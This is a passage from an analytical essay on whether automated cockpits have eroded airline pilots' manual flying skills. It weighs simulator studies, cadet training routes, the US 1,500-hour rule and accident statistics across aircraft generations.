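The difference between the fleets was small when measured in feet. At a height of 1,000 feet, a glideslope error of 0.17 dots is a little over 20 feet, and an error of 0.41 dots is about 55 feet. A passenger would not notice, and the aircraft would still be well inside the one-dot limit. Most of the erosion that Haslbeck and Hoermann measured was too small for Casner's group to have counted as an error.

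In the smaller comparison, however, Haslbeck and colleagues found that 9 of the 57 pilots strayed more than one dot from a beam and would have failed that part of a licence test. Seven were long-haul captains (26 percent of their group) and two were short-haul first officers (7 percent). These counts are too small to establish that the long-haul captains fail more often (Fisher's exact test, p of about .07). The evidence for a difference in average accuracy is much stronger.

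Airspeed is the more worrying weakness. In Ebbatson's study, airspeed control was the part of tracking most closely linked to recent practice, and Casner's pilots also made many of their raw-data errors in speed. A pilot who is 50 feet above the glideslope can correct gradually, but one who lets the speed fall may have too little energy to land safely or climb away.

Ebbatson describes how this happened to an Airbus A321 approaching East Midlands Airport in England. The crew chose to hand-fly with the flight director on but had not selected the approach mode, so its bars gave no guidance to descend. When they found they were slightly high, they turned the flight director off and continued on raw data. The aircraft swung around the beams and lost too much speed, and the pilot had to raise the nose so far for landing that the tail struck the runway. The original error was a small one in managing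 the automation, but poor hand-flying turned it into an accident.

### Do pilots know how rusty they are?

Gillen's pilots rated their instrument skills higher than their test results justified. Such overconfidence could make decay worse, because a pilot who feels competent has less reason to practise. It also makes surveys of pilots' confidence, such as Bhana's, a poor substitute for simulator tests.

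Yet many pilots recognise that their manual skills have declined. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent said that flying highly automated aircraft had weakened those skills. In a 1998 Australian survey cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, 43 percent said their skills had declined since they moved to advanced aircraft. Ebbatson noticed that several British landing incidents happened shortly before the pilot was due for a simulator check. He thought some pilots were turning off the automation to practise because they doubted their ability.

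These findings don't necessarily conflict. A pilot can know that a skill has faded and still overestimate what is left, especially if ordinary flying doesn't test it. People may also admit a problem in others more readily than in themselves. Ebbatson cites a 1985 survey of pilots who had recently moved to the Boeing 767, in which more than 80 percent strongly agreed that the new technology could weaken manual skills, but 63 percent thought their own had suffered. The gap might reflect bias, or some pilots might have kept their skills through practice, since 87 percent said they tried to hand-fly as much as possible on every flight.

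### The pandemic layoffs

The COVID-19 pandemic could have provided a better test of skill decay. Airlines grounded many pilots in 2020 for reasons unrelated to how well they flew, and later brought them back. Comparing each pilot's scores from before and after the break would avoid most of the problems with comparing long-haul and short-haul pilots. However, no published study seems to have done this for hand-flying. The recent US experiment on pilots who had been away for up to two years mainly tested cognitive skills and had no scores from before their absence.

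Researchers still rely on older studies to estimate how fast the skill fades. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses a formula to calculate how often pilots should practise. The formula assumes that skill falls by the same proportion in each period without practice. Leonidov based the rate partly on Casner's experiment, which could not measure a rate of loss because it tested each pilot on only one occasion. An airline therefore can't use the formula to work out how many weeks a pilot can safely go without hand-flying.

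## Are pilots who trained for automated cockpits worse than those who came up another way?

Airline cadets, who go almost straight from flight school to a jet, pass the same checks as colleagues who spent years flying elsewhere first. Examiners give cadets high marks less often, especially early on, but inexperience probably explains much of the gap.

Comparing the two groups is the closest thing to a direct test of never-skilling, but it is rough because the researchers did not record how much automation each pilot had trained with. Cadets are also younger than other recruits and have fewer flight hours, and airlines select them differently. Like other recruits, cadets learn to fly by hand in light aircraft before moving to an airliner.

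### Four routes into an airline

Some pilots come from the military. Others come from general aviation (most civilian flying outside the airlines), where they often build up flight hours by teaching. Cadets train for a particular airline from the start and usually join it with a few hundred hours.

The fourth route, the Multi-crew Pilot Licence (MPL), is a kind of cadet training that the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced in 2006. Students do much of their flying in simulators, as half of a two-pilot crew, and qualify as first officers.

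The MPL looks the most likely of the four to produce never-skilling, because simulator sessions replace much of the time that other students spend in light aircraft. But an instructor can switch off the automation in a simulator, so an MPL student may get plenty of raw-data practice. A general aviation pilot may get less of it than people assume, because glass cockpits have spread to small aircraft and a flight instructor can now log hundreds of hours with a magenta course line on the screen.

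### Low-hour pilots on ordinary flights

Todd and Thomas (2012), in *Flight hours and flight crew performance in commercial aviation*, tested whether pilots with few hours fly worse on normal flights. Trained observers sat in the cockpit on 287 short-haul flights at one Australian airline. According to Werfelman (2012), in *A Measure of Time*, about 17 percent of the first officers had 1,500 hours or fewer, which put them in the low-hour group.

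The observers checked each approach at 1,000 and 500 feet. They recorded whether the aircraft had the right speed, descent rate, thrust, flight path, and flap and landing-gear settings, and whether the crew had finished their briefings and checklists. Low-hour and high-hour pilots did not differ significantly on any of these.

Low-hour first officers turned off the autopilot later in the descent than high-hour first officers, at an average of 655 feet compared with 1,168 feet. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, the low-hour group would hand-fly for about 55 seconds before landing and the high-hour group for about 100 seconds.

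This makes the equal scores less reassuring, because the observers were partly comparing experienced pilots with an autopilot. At the 1,000-foot check, the average low-hour first officer still had the autopilot on. By the 500-foot check, that pilot had been hand-flying for about 13 seconds, which left little time for the approach to go wrong.

Todd and Thomas thought the low-hour pilots might rely on automation because they were not yet experts, or might sensibly leave it on to free their attention for other tasks. The experienced first officers might have been disconnecting the automation early to practise for promotion to captain. Whatever the reason, the low-hour pilots were getting less hand-flying practice on each approach than the more experienced pilots.

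Crews of two low-hour pilots scored lower on cooperation. Crews with an experienced captain and a low-hour first officer scored lower on monitoring and cross-checking each other's work. Both differences were small and could have been due to chance. The more experienced pilot may also have taken the harder flights, which would have made the low-hour pilots look better than they were.

### Cadets at three airlines

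Flight hours are only a stand-in for training route. In *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment*, a study for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Todd and Thomas (2013) used records from three airlines to compare cadets with "direct entry" pilots, who had already flown for other airlines, in general aviation or in the military.

The records came from simulator checks, which include emergencies such as engine failures, and from line checks, in which an examiner watches a normal flight. Examiners marked most items from 1 to 5. The researchers counted 2 or 3 as meeting the standard and 4 or 5 as exceeding it.

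| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots tested | Second officers | First officers | First officers |
| Time of simulator check | On joining | After five years | Within first five years |
| Simulator records (cadet / direct entry) | 78 / 395 | 35 / 81 | 33 / 134 |
| Line-check records (cadet / direct entry) | 22 / 175 | 45 / 106 | 56 / 195 |
| Average hours at testing (cadet / direct entry) | 1,042 / 4,729 | 3,984 / 11,158 | 1,185 / 6,923 |
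| Measures on which cadets did significantly worse (p of .01 or less) | Seven in the simulator, leadership on the line | None | Leadership in both checks, landing on the line |

Every pilot was proficient by the end of the checks, although some at Airline C failed items on a line check and had to fly another. Todd and Thomas went too far in concluding that there was no evidence that cadets were less competent. Airlines don't keep pilots on the line if they can't pass these checks, so a pass rate near 100 percent reveals little about differences in skill. The marks above the minimum are more informative, and the cadets often scored lower on those.

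The gap was widest at Airline A. Examiners rated 91 percent of direct-entry pilots above the standard on the instrument approach, compared with 69 percent of cadets. For a normal landing, the figures were 88 and 73 percent. The cadets also did worse on situation awareness, or keeping track of the aircraft and what is happening around it. They did not do significantly worse in the stall exercise.

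However, Airline A's second officers are relief pilots who sit at the controls only in the cruise, so its cadets had little chance to practise landings at work. Most of the direct-entry pilots had come from general aviation or similar flying, where they would have landed often. A lack of practice could produce this gap even if the cadets' training had involved no automation.

At Airline B, where the cadets had been flying as first officers for five years, the two groups' marks were much closer. The cadets still tended to score a little lower in the simulator, most clearly on teamwork and communication (p = .018). With only 35 cadets, the study could have missed a moderate difference. On the line check, they did better at communication than the direct-entry pilots, with 95.5 percent above the standard compared with 84.9 percent. The study's discussion mistakenly reverses the line-check result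 and offers an explanation for why cadets communicate less well.

Todd and Thomas suggest that the differences had narrowed by the five-year mark. But they compared the training routes at Airline B only once, so nobody knows how large the gap was when those cadets joined, and it may have been small all along.

A second comparison, by flight hours, gives some support to the idea that cadets catch up. Airline B had 19 simulator records from pilots with under 1,500 hours, all of them former cadets. Of these, 16 percent were above the standard for handling the aircraft, compared with 69 percent of the high-hour group, which included 43 former cadets. After five years, former cadets were close to the direct-entry pilots, which suggests that the cadet route itself was not the main problem.

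The study's summary makes the training route look more important than it was. According to the summary, leadership and situation awareness differed significantly at all three airlines, but in the comparison by training route, neither skill differed significantly at Airline B. The claim holds for the comparison by hours if one accepts a slightly looser threshold for leadership at Airline A.

Some of these gaps may come from how examiners mark. Todd and Thomas warn that examiners tend to give the mark they expect for a pilot's experience, so a cadet might get a 3 for flying that would earn a captain a 4. Because the study drew its line between 3 and 4, that difference would move a pilot from "exceeding" to "meeting" the standard. At Airline B, the low-hour pilots' marks did seem to stop at 3. Flight recorder data would avoid this problem because they don't depend on an examiner's expectations.

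Ebbatson did measure hand-flying directly, and also found that training route predicted it poorly. Together, the two studies make a large, lasting weakness among cadets unlikely, at least at these airlines. They cannot rule out a smaller weakness, or one that all the pilots share.

### Separating automation from inexperience

Cadets are a poor proxy for pilots who trained with automation. The cadets at Airline A had about a quarter of the direct-entry pilots' hours. Even if the two groups had equal experience, researchers would need to know how much of their training the pilots flew without a flight director or a moving map. Airlines rarely need that information, and none of these studies recorded it.

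Comparing MPL graduates with ordinary cadets at the same airline would remove much of the difference in hours and age. None of the pilots in the 2013 study held an MPL, so its findings in favour of cadets do not apply to MPL graduates. Even a fair comparison would mainly show whether simulator time can replace time in a real aircraft. A test of never-skilling would also have to measure how well both groups fly on raw data.

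Another approach is to train students on a glass cockpit and then move them to round dials, or the reverse. This avoids comparing beginners with veterans, but a student may do badly after the switch only because the instruments look unfamiliar. Researchers would need to move students in both directions and give them time to adjust. If the glass-trained students adjusted within a few hours, they probably already had the underlying skill.

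A glass cockpit is also distinct from an autopilot. A student can hand-fly an entire course with electronic displays, or leave the autopilot on in a cockpit with round dials. An experiment on displays could show that students learn a weaker instrument scan or don't learn to work out their position without a map, but it could not show what happens to students who rarely move the controls.

### The 1,500-hour rule

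After the crash of Colgan 3407, the US Congress passed a law in 2010 that raised the requirements for new first officers. Until the new requirements took effect on 1 August 2013, an airline could hire a first officer with a commercial pilot certificate, which requires about 250 flight hours. First officers now need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours and a minimum age of 23. Both pilots in the Colgan crash had more than 1,500 hours.

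There are exceptions for pilots with more structured training. *The Impact of the First Officer Qualification Ruling* (Shane, 2015) describes a restricted certificate open to pilots aged 21 and over. Military pilots need 750 hours, graduates with an approved bachelor's degree in aviation need 1,000, and those with an approved two-year degree need 1,250.

The rule works as a natural experiment because it made most new pilots spend longer flying elsewhere before they could join an airline. If newcomers are weak because they reach automated cockpits too soon, the extra time should help. The test is indirect because a pilot can meet the rule's minimums for cross-country, night and instrument flying in a light aircraft with a glass cockpit and an autopilot.

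### More hours, worse results in training

The Pilot Source Studies, a series that began in 2010, use records from US regional airlines to see which new pilots do well in the airlines' own training. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared pilots hired before and after the rule took effect, using records from 13 airlines for the earlier group and 19 for the later one.

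| | Hired before | Hired after |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight hours | 1,597 | 3,071 |
| Average hours spent instructing | 689 | 940 |
| Former military pilots | 3% | 12% |
| Pilots with an aviation degree | 66% | 51% |
| Completed airline training | 93% | 84% |
| Average extra training events per pilot | 0.52 | 1.20 |

The pilots hired after the rule had nearly twice as many hours as those hired before it, but failed to complete training more than twice as often. They also needed more extra sessions. The true increase in extra sessions may be larger, because some airlines had lengthened their standard courses and no longer counted some of that training as extra.

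This is evidence against the idea that more hours of any kind make better airline pilots. It is only weak evidence that the rule made pilots worse, because the airlines were also hiring different people. Many of the later recruits were changing careers, including some former business owners, lawyers and mechanics. The average of 3,071 hours is about twice what the rule requires, so the rule alone can't explain that average.

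Shane found a similar decline at one regional airline, among 232 pilots hired before the rule and 184 hired after it. The decline was significant only among pilots with at least 1,500 hours, which suggests that the airline was now drawing on a different pool of experienced pilots. But only 21 of the later recruits had fewer than 1,500 hours, so she could easily have missed a decline among them. Her earlier records also came from the first Pilot Source Study, so the two results are not fully independent.

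*Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) repeated the work with 9,776 pilots hired by five regional airlines between 2015 and 2018. Of the pilots no longer in training, 89 percent had completed it. The rate was 94 percent among pilots with 1,000 to 1,500 flight hours and nearly 96 percent among those with 750 to 999.

The results by age are more relevant to the generational claim. Of the pilots hired between the ages of 21 and 25, most of whom had learned to fly after glass cockpits reached small aircraft, 96 percent completed training. The completion rate fell steadily with time since college, from about 95 percent for pilots who had graduated within the previous five years to 50 percent for those who had graduated more than 35 years earlier.

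If pilots who trained for automated cockpits were generally less capable, one would expect the opposite. But a 58-year-old joining a regional airline is not typical of that generation of pilots, many of whom were already captains at larger airlines. Some older recruits may have flown little for years. People who learn procedures and computer systems quickly also do better on the course, and young pilots could be good at that but still poor at raw-data flying.

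Former military pilots needed fewer extra sessions than civilians but were no more likely to complete training. Graduates of accredited flight degrees did better on both measures. Their programmes may have taught them better or attracted stronger students. High college grades were also associated with success, so selection is plausibly part of the explanation.

Flight hours and training results are not closely related. In the before-and-after study, total hours and having an accredited flight degree together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in extra training. Findings on the best number of hours also conflict within the series. Pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours did best in the 2010 study, but in the 2012 study this group needed more extra training and those with 1,001 to 1,500 hours did better.

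The body that accredits flight degrees commissioned the 2018 study and employed its lead author, so it had an interest in the finding that accredited graduates do well. The finding may still be right, but someone with no stake in it should check it. All these studies measure success in training. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not directly measure safety and that they are assuming a link between training success and safety.

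### Has the rule made flying safer?

Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, studied 50 major airline accidents between 1991 and 2010. Only two of the first officers had fewer than 1,500 flight hours, and investigators did not cite pilot performance as a cause or contributing factor in either accident. Boss and colleagues concluded that these findings do not support the 1,500-hour requirement.

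Two pilots are too few to answer the question. The researchers report a significant difference between low-hour and high-hour first officers (p = .035), but the test they used is unreliable with such a small group. An exact test on the same numbers gives a p-value of about .10. The researchers also point out that airlines probably employed very few first officers with under 1,500 hours.

A bigger problem with using these accidents to judge a hiring rule is that the study recorded pilots' hours when they crashed, not when the airline hired them. A first officer who joined with 300 hours could pass 1,500 within a few years and would then count as experienced. The Colgan first officer, for example, had fewer than 1,500 hours when she was hired but more when she crashed. The study therefore cannot show how many of these pilots the rule would have kept out.

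It found that first officers with only a commercial certificate were involved in 3 of the 31 accidents up to 2000 (10 percent) and 9 of the 19 after that (47 percent). This increase does not clearly support the rule, because nobody knows what share of all first officers held only that certificate in either period. If airlines had started hiring many more of them, their share of accidents would have risen even if they flew as safely as anyone else.

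Research on other groups suggests that experience does matter. Todd and Thomas cite a 2003 study of commuter and air-taxi pilots, in which those with under 5,000 hours were almost twice as likely to crash as those with more. The risk levelled off at around 10,000 hours. This supports the idea behind the rule, but doesn't justify a threshold of 1,500 hours in particular.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, says the 1,500-hour rule has saved lives. Perkinson (2026) makes the union's case in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, writing that US airline accidents killed nearly 1,100 people in the 20 years before the rule and that the fatality rate fell by 99.8 percent between 2010 and 2024.

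The fall is very large, but it is hard to attribute to the rule. The count starts in 2010, three years before airlines had to comply. The same law brought in better training for recovering from a loss of control, tighter limits on working hours and new safety management systems, any of which could have helped. Investigators did not cite pilot performance in about a third of the 50 earlier accidents that Boss and colleagues studied. The period Perkinson chose ends just before two accidents in 2025, which he mentions separately.

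Both sides have money at stake. Regional airlines want more pilots to hire, and a union generally gains bargaining power when qualified workers are scarce. ALPA blames low pay for the airlines' trouble hiring, while many of the rule's critics blame the rule.

In 2022 Republic Airways, a regional airline, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let graduates of its academy qualify with 750 hours, as military pilots can. The FAA refused. Perkinson also accuses another regional airline, SkyWest, of sidestepping the rule through a subsidiary that flies 30-seat jets under commuter regulations. The government approved this arrangement in 2025.

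Bryan Bedford, the FAA's current administrator, who used to run Republic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that he fully supported the 1,500-hour rule alongside structured training. Smith and colleagues would instead let structured training replace some of those hours, so that graduates of accredited flight degrees could join an airline with 750.

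## Has flying become less safe as automated cockpits spread?

Flying has become much safer as automated cockpits spread. A passenger's risk of dying on a flight has roughly halved every ten years since the late 1960s, and the most automated jets have the lowest rate of fatal accidents. If automation has weakened airline pilots' skills, the harm has been smaller than the gains from everything else that improved.

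The accident record is poor evidence of how well pilots fly, because a better aircraft can prevent a crash that a weak pilot would have caused. The record is less encouraging for light aircraft, where glass cockpits brought no clear improvement in safety.

### The risk to passengers

MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk that a passenger boarding a scheduled flight will die on it. Their figures up to 2017 are in newmobility.news' *MIT* (2024), and the most recent one is in Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*.

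| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

Glass cockpits entered airline service in the early 1980s. The largest decade-to-decade safety gain came in 2008–2017, when the risk of flying fell by almost two thirds, even though that decade includes the crashes of Air France 447, Colgan 3407 and Asiana 214. If glass cockpits had made pilots dangerous, safety gains should have slowed or reversed as those cockpits became normal.

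US airlines improved even faster. Barnett (2015) put a passenger's risk of death at 1 in 2.9 million flights for 1994–1996, which included the Cali crash, and at 1 in 56.1 million for 2007–2015. The risk fell by 95 percent, more than the 80 percent cut the Federal Aviation Administration had aimed for.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, on 38.7 million flights in 2025. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Deaths on board rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, but 241 of the 2025 deaths were on an Air India Boeing 787 that crashed after takeoff from Ahmedabad in June.

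IATA also recorded no accidents in 2025 in which a crew lost control in flight, for only the second year on record. Poor hand-flying should show up most clearly in this category. But IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts 279 of the year's 394 deaths under "Other End State", which includes accidents IATA does not yet have enough information to classify. Among these are the Air India crash and the crash of a turboprop that lost height after takeoff and hit the sea. Investigators may eventually decide that some of these crews lost control, so the count could rise.

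### Airbus's four generations of jet

Unlike these figures, Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, published in February 2026, distinguishes between kinds of cockpit. It covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats and sorts them into four generations by their technology.

| Generation | In service from | Defining technology | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) |
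|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Round dials, early autopilots | Boeing 707, DC-8 | 2.45 (last plotted value) |
| 2 | 1964 | Round dials, better autopilots and autothrottles | Boeing 727, DC-9 | 1.11 (last plotted value) |
| 3 | 1980 | Glass cockpits, FMCs, terrain warnings | Boeing 757, most 737s | 0.14 (2016–2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection | Airbus A320 and A330, Boeing 777 and 787 | 0.04 (2016–2025) |

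In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and can therefore apply envelope protection. In Airbus's data, these jets made 59 percent of flights in 2025, and third-generation jets made nearly all the rest.

The third generation's rate of 0.14 is slightly worse than its 0.12 for the ten years to 2024. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted for 2025 involved third-generation jets. One jet collided in mid-air with a military helicopter, a cargo aircraft left the runway and killed two people in a vehicle, and another cargo aircraft crashed on takeoff. At least the collision and the takeoff crash are not obvious cases of poor hand-flying.

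Airbus left out the Air India crash, which involved a fourth-generation jet, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would not change the comparison much. Fourth-generation jets have made so many flights in the past decade that one more accident would add less than 0.01 to their rate.

The widest gap is in loss of control, the biggest cause of fatal jet accidents over the past 20 years. Over their time in service, fourth-generation jets have had 91 percent fewer fatal accidents of this kind per flight than third-generation jets. The fourth generation had none between 2016 and 2025, while the third had about 0.06 per million flights. At that rate, the fourth generation's 21 million flights in 2025 alone would have produced about one such accident, so a decade without any is unlikely to be luck.

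### Which generations test the claim?

Third- and fourth-generation airliners both have glass cockpits and FMCs, and in both the autopilot usually does most of the flying, so comparing the two generations does not really compare less automated cockpits with more automated ones. A Boeing 737 captain can follow a magenta line as passively as an A320 captain. The main difference between the two aircraft is envelope protection, and loss of control accounts for more than half of the gap in their fatal accident rates.

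This comparison therefore shows how well the software works, but it is weak evidence about the pilots' skill. If an A320 pilot and a 737 pilot both panic and pull the controls all the way back, the A320 in normal law will not stall, while the 737 may. The statistics could then include only the 737 pilot, even if both pilots were equally bad.

The move from second- to third-generation aircraft bears more directly on the magenta-line claim, because it introduced the map, the FMC and the magenta line. Vanderburgh's colleagues were making this move when they left the 727 and DC-9 for the 757. The two most relevant accident types became rarer between these generations.

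One type of accident is controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without losing control. The Cali crash was of this type, and an error with the flight management computer (FMC) led to it. Third-generation jets have nevertheless had 87 percent fewer fatal accidents of this type per flight than second-generation jets. Airbus credits the glass cockpit, the FMC and the terrain warning system, which alerts crews when they are heading for high ground. It does not separate their effects, so the map display may account for much of the drop or only a little.

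The last values Airbus plots for fatal loss-of-control accidents are 0.34 per million flights for second-generation jets and 0.06 for third-generation jets. This is the best evidence in the airline data against the magenta-line claim. Third-generation jets give pilots plenty of automation to depend on but no envelope protection to save them from a handling error. If dependence on automation had badly damaged hand-flying, crews should have lost control more often in these aircraft.

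However, Airbus stops plotting a generation once it makes fewer than a million flights a year, so the second generation's figure comes from an earlier period than the third's. Airlines also improved training and teamwork in the meantime, and the last operators of old jets may have been less safe in other ways. The fall is so large that glass cockpits are unlikely to have caused a large net increase in these accidents, but an unknown part of the fall had other causes.

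Where an airline is based can matter more than which generation of jet it flies. In IATA's figures for 2021–2025, African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights, almost 40 times the North Asian rate of 0.14. In Airbus's figures, third-generation jets have three or four times the fatal accident rate of fourth-generation jets. If airlines with weaker safety records fly more of the older designs, some of that difference comes from the airlines, and Airbus does not adjust for this.

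### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

Light aircraft allow a closer comparison because manufacturers sold the same models first with round dials and then, within a few years, with screens. Light-aircraft pilots usually fly alone and get far less training and checking than airline crews, so software and colleagues catch fewer of their mistakes.

The NTSB's *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010) looked at single-engine aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. According to Plane & Pilot, 5,516 of them had glass cockpits and 2,848 had conventional instruments. Between 2002 and 2008, the glass group had 125 accidents, 39 of them fatal, and the conventional group had 141, 23 of them fatal. Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* gives the fatal accident rates for 2006 and 2007 as 1.03 per 100,000 flight hours with glass cockpits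 and 0.43 with conventional instruments.

The glass-cockpit pilots did worse on this measure even though they had more flight experience and were more likely to hold an instrument rating. But the NTSB found that they also made longer trips and spent more time flying on instruments, when accidents are more often fatal. Flight schools more often used the conventional aircraft, whose accidents tended to be low-speed mishaps during takeoff and landing.

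The result also depends on the measure of exposure. Glass-cockpit aircraft had slightly fewer fatal accidents per thousand built (7, against 8 in the comparison group). But they flew fewer hours a year, which makes their record look worse per flight hour.

One of the NTSB's cases shows that screens can create new problems even for a skilled pilot. In 2007 a pilot over New Mexico had a blocked pitot tube, the same part that iced up on Air France 447. With round dials, he would have lost only his airspeed reading. His glass display also stopped showing altitude and rate of climb, and gave only a computer failure message.

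A later analysis by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's (AOPA) Air Safety Institute suggests that aircraft type explains much of the NTSB's result. In *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, Kenny objected that the NTSB had not allowed for changes in the fleet. Many buyers were choosing fast new designs from Cirrus and Columbia just as manufacturers switched to glass. Kenny therefore compared glass with round dials within groups of similar aircraft, using accidents between 2001 and 2010. The rates below, calculated from his counts, are per thousand aircraft-years (a thousand aircraft in service for one year).

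| Aircraft | Instruments | Accidents | Accident rate | Fatal accidents | Fatal accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trainers (Cessna 172, Piper PA-28) | Round dials | 301 | 8.7 | 31 | 0.9 |
| | Glass | 60 | 8.9 | 4 | 0.6 |
| More powerful older designs | Round dials | 188 | 3.7 | 60 | 1.2 |
| | Glass | 56 | 3.5 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Cirrus and Columbia | Round dials | 17 | 5.5 | 6 | 1.9 |
| | Glass | 104 | 4.4 | 43 | 1.8 |
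| All three groups | Round dials | 506 | 5.8 | 97 | 1.1 |
| | Glass | 220 | 4.7 | 59 | 1.3 |

Within each group, the glass-cockpit aircraft had a slightly lower fatal accident rate, but their rate was higher when the groups were combined. This is because Cirrus and Columbia aircraft, which had by far the highest fatal accident rates whatever their instruments, made up about half of the glass fleet's time in service but less than 4 percent of the round-dial fleet's. The combined figures show the NTSB's pattern of fewer accidents but more deaths in glass-cockpit aircraft.

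Stalls were also more closely associated with the aircraft's design than with its instruments. They caused 14 of the 43 fatal accidents in glass-cockpit Cirrus and Columbia aircraft. In the more powerful older designs, they caused 1 of the 12 fatal accidents with glass cockpits and 7 of the 60 with round dials. Cirrus aircraft still have glass cockpits, but according to Aviation Consumer's *Cirrus at 25*, their fatal accident rate has been falling since 2012, when it was 1.6 per 100,000 hours.

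One of Kenny's findings fits the claim that pilots' handling has suffered. Accidents during takeoffs, landings and abandoned landings were more common with glass panels in all three groups, by about 12 percent in the small trainers and 23 percent in the more powerful older designs. Pilots fly these phases by hand, mostly looking outside. In AOPA's *Report compares glass, analog panel safety*, Kenny suggests that pilots may be staring at the screens, or that a needle is easier to read than a number when speed and altitude change quickly.

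Either habit could come from unfamiliarity, since most pilots at the time had presumably learned on round dials. Kenny proposed checking whether the difference shrinks as more pilots start out in glass cockpits. If it does, the problem was the change of instruments. If it persists among pilots who have never flown anything else, never-skilling becomes more plausible, though the displays could still be the cause.

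Kenny's figures are rougher than they look in the table. He had no flight hours for individual models, so an aircraft that sat in a hangar counts as much as one that flew every day. Some of the aircraft he counted as round-dial had probably been refitted with screens. AOPA also removed the report from its website, and its notice gives no reason. The comparison is still a good reason not to read the NTSB's higher fatal rate as a sign that glass cockpits produce worse pilots, but someone should repeat it with proper data on flight hours.

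### Can better aircraft hide weaker pilots?

An airline pilot's weak flying causes a crash only if something goes wrong that requires good flying, the pilot handles it badly, and the aircraft's design doesn't keep the mistake from becoming fatal. Newer aircraft have made such problems less likely to arise and pilots' mistakes less likely to be fatal, so accidents can become rarer even if pilots get worse at flying.

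Suppose that on older jets, pilots needed hand-flying skill in 100 emergencies per million flights and crashed in one percent of them, or once per million flights. Now suppose that newer jets have only ten such emergencies per million flights, but pilots are out of practice and crash in two percent of them. The crash rate falls to 0.2 per million flights, a fifth of what it was, even though pilots are twice as likely to crash in each emergency.

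The simulator studies suggest something like this has happened, at least on a small scale. The long-haul captains who hand-flew less accurately in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues were flying the A340, a fourth-generation aircraft, and that generation has the best safety record.

Tail strikes usually happen when a pilot raises the nose too far during a hand-flown takeoff or landing. IATA counted nine in 2025, more than any other type of accident. Eight involved jets, five of them fourth-generation by Airbus's classification. That is close to the generation's 59 percent share of jet flights, so the newest jets showed no advantage in this kind of accident. Eight events are too few to prove much, and three of the five were A321s, whose long fuselage makes a tail strike more likely. But the pattern is another hint that aircraft may have improved more than pilots' handling of them.

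The masking argument, that aircraft compensate for a decline in pilots' skills, can be used to explain any good safety record, so accident statistics cannot disprove it. Supporting it requires separate evidence that skills have declined. For hand-flying, that evidence shows a loss of precision that usually stays within licence limits, which is much milder than the generational claim.

Airbus's interest in the conclusion is also a reason for caution. Its aircraft made 79 percent of all fourth-generation flights in 2025, and the A320, its main competitor to the Boeing 737, was the first aircraft of that generation. The classification puts the A320 in the safest group and even the recent 737 MAX in the one below. Airbus's counts are probably sound, since they draw on official accident reports and industry databases that others can check. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture.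 Its claim that envelope protection caused the fall in loss-of-control accidents is more open to dispute, but plausible given how the software works.

### The crew and the aircraft together

A defender of automation can accept all of this and reply that passengers depend on the crew and the aircraft together, and that combination has become much safer. An airline that brought back round dials to keep its pilots sharp would probably cause more deaths than it prevented. On this view, a skill that pilots rarely need is worth keeping only as far as it prevents accidents, and some loss of precision is acceptable.

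This is a good answer to whether automation has made flying more dangerous, but it does not show that pilots have kept their skills. It also depends on the aircraft continuing to make those skills unnecessary. They became necessary on Air France 447, when the envelope protection switched off along with the autopilot.

The need for old skills can also grow again. Airliners now rely heavily on satellite navigation, and some people, often near war zones, jam its signals or broadcast false ones. Reports of jamming to IATA rose by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of false signals by 193 percent. Airliners have other ways to work out their position, and IATA labels none of the accidents it lists for 2025 as involving signal interference. But a crew that can't trust its map display has to navigate by other means, which most of the pilots in Casner's experiment did badly.

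## Could safety data show that a generation of pilots had lost skill?

Accident statistics could show a loss of skill only very slowly, because fatal accidents are so rare that even a doubled rate would take more than a decade to detect. Airlines collect far more data on ordinary flights and simulator checks, but little of it measures how well pilots fly by hand. When US government auditors looked into this in 2014 and 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no way of finding out how often airline pilots flew by hand.

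### Too few accidents

Suppose airlines normally expect ten fatal accidents over a certain number of flights. The actual count will vary by chance, and if accidents happen independently, it will follow a Poisson distribution and fall between 5 and 15 about 92 percent of the time. An analyst who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm has to see at least 16 accidents before concluding that the rate has risen.

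If the rate has doubled, the analyst should expect 20 accidents and has an 84 percent chance of seeing 16 or more. Researchers usually aim for at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, so ten accidents expected at the old rate is about the minimum for detecting a doubling.

The newest generation of jets, those with envelope protection, has about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. At that rate, it takes about 250 million flights to produce ten fatal accidents. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports just over 293 million flights for this generation from 1988 to the end of 2025, so a test that needed ten fatal accidents would require data from most of the flights these jets have made.

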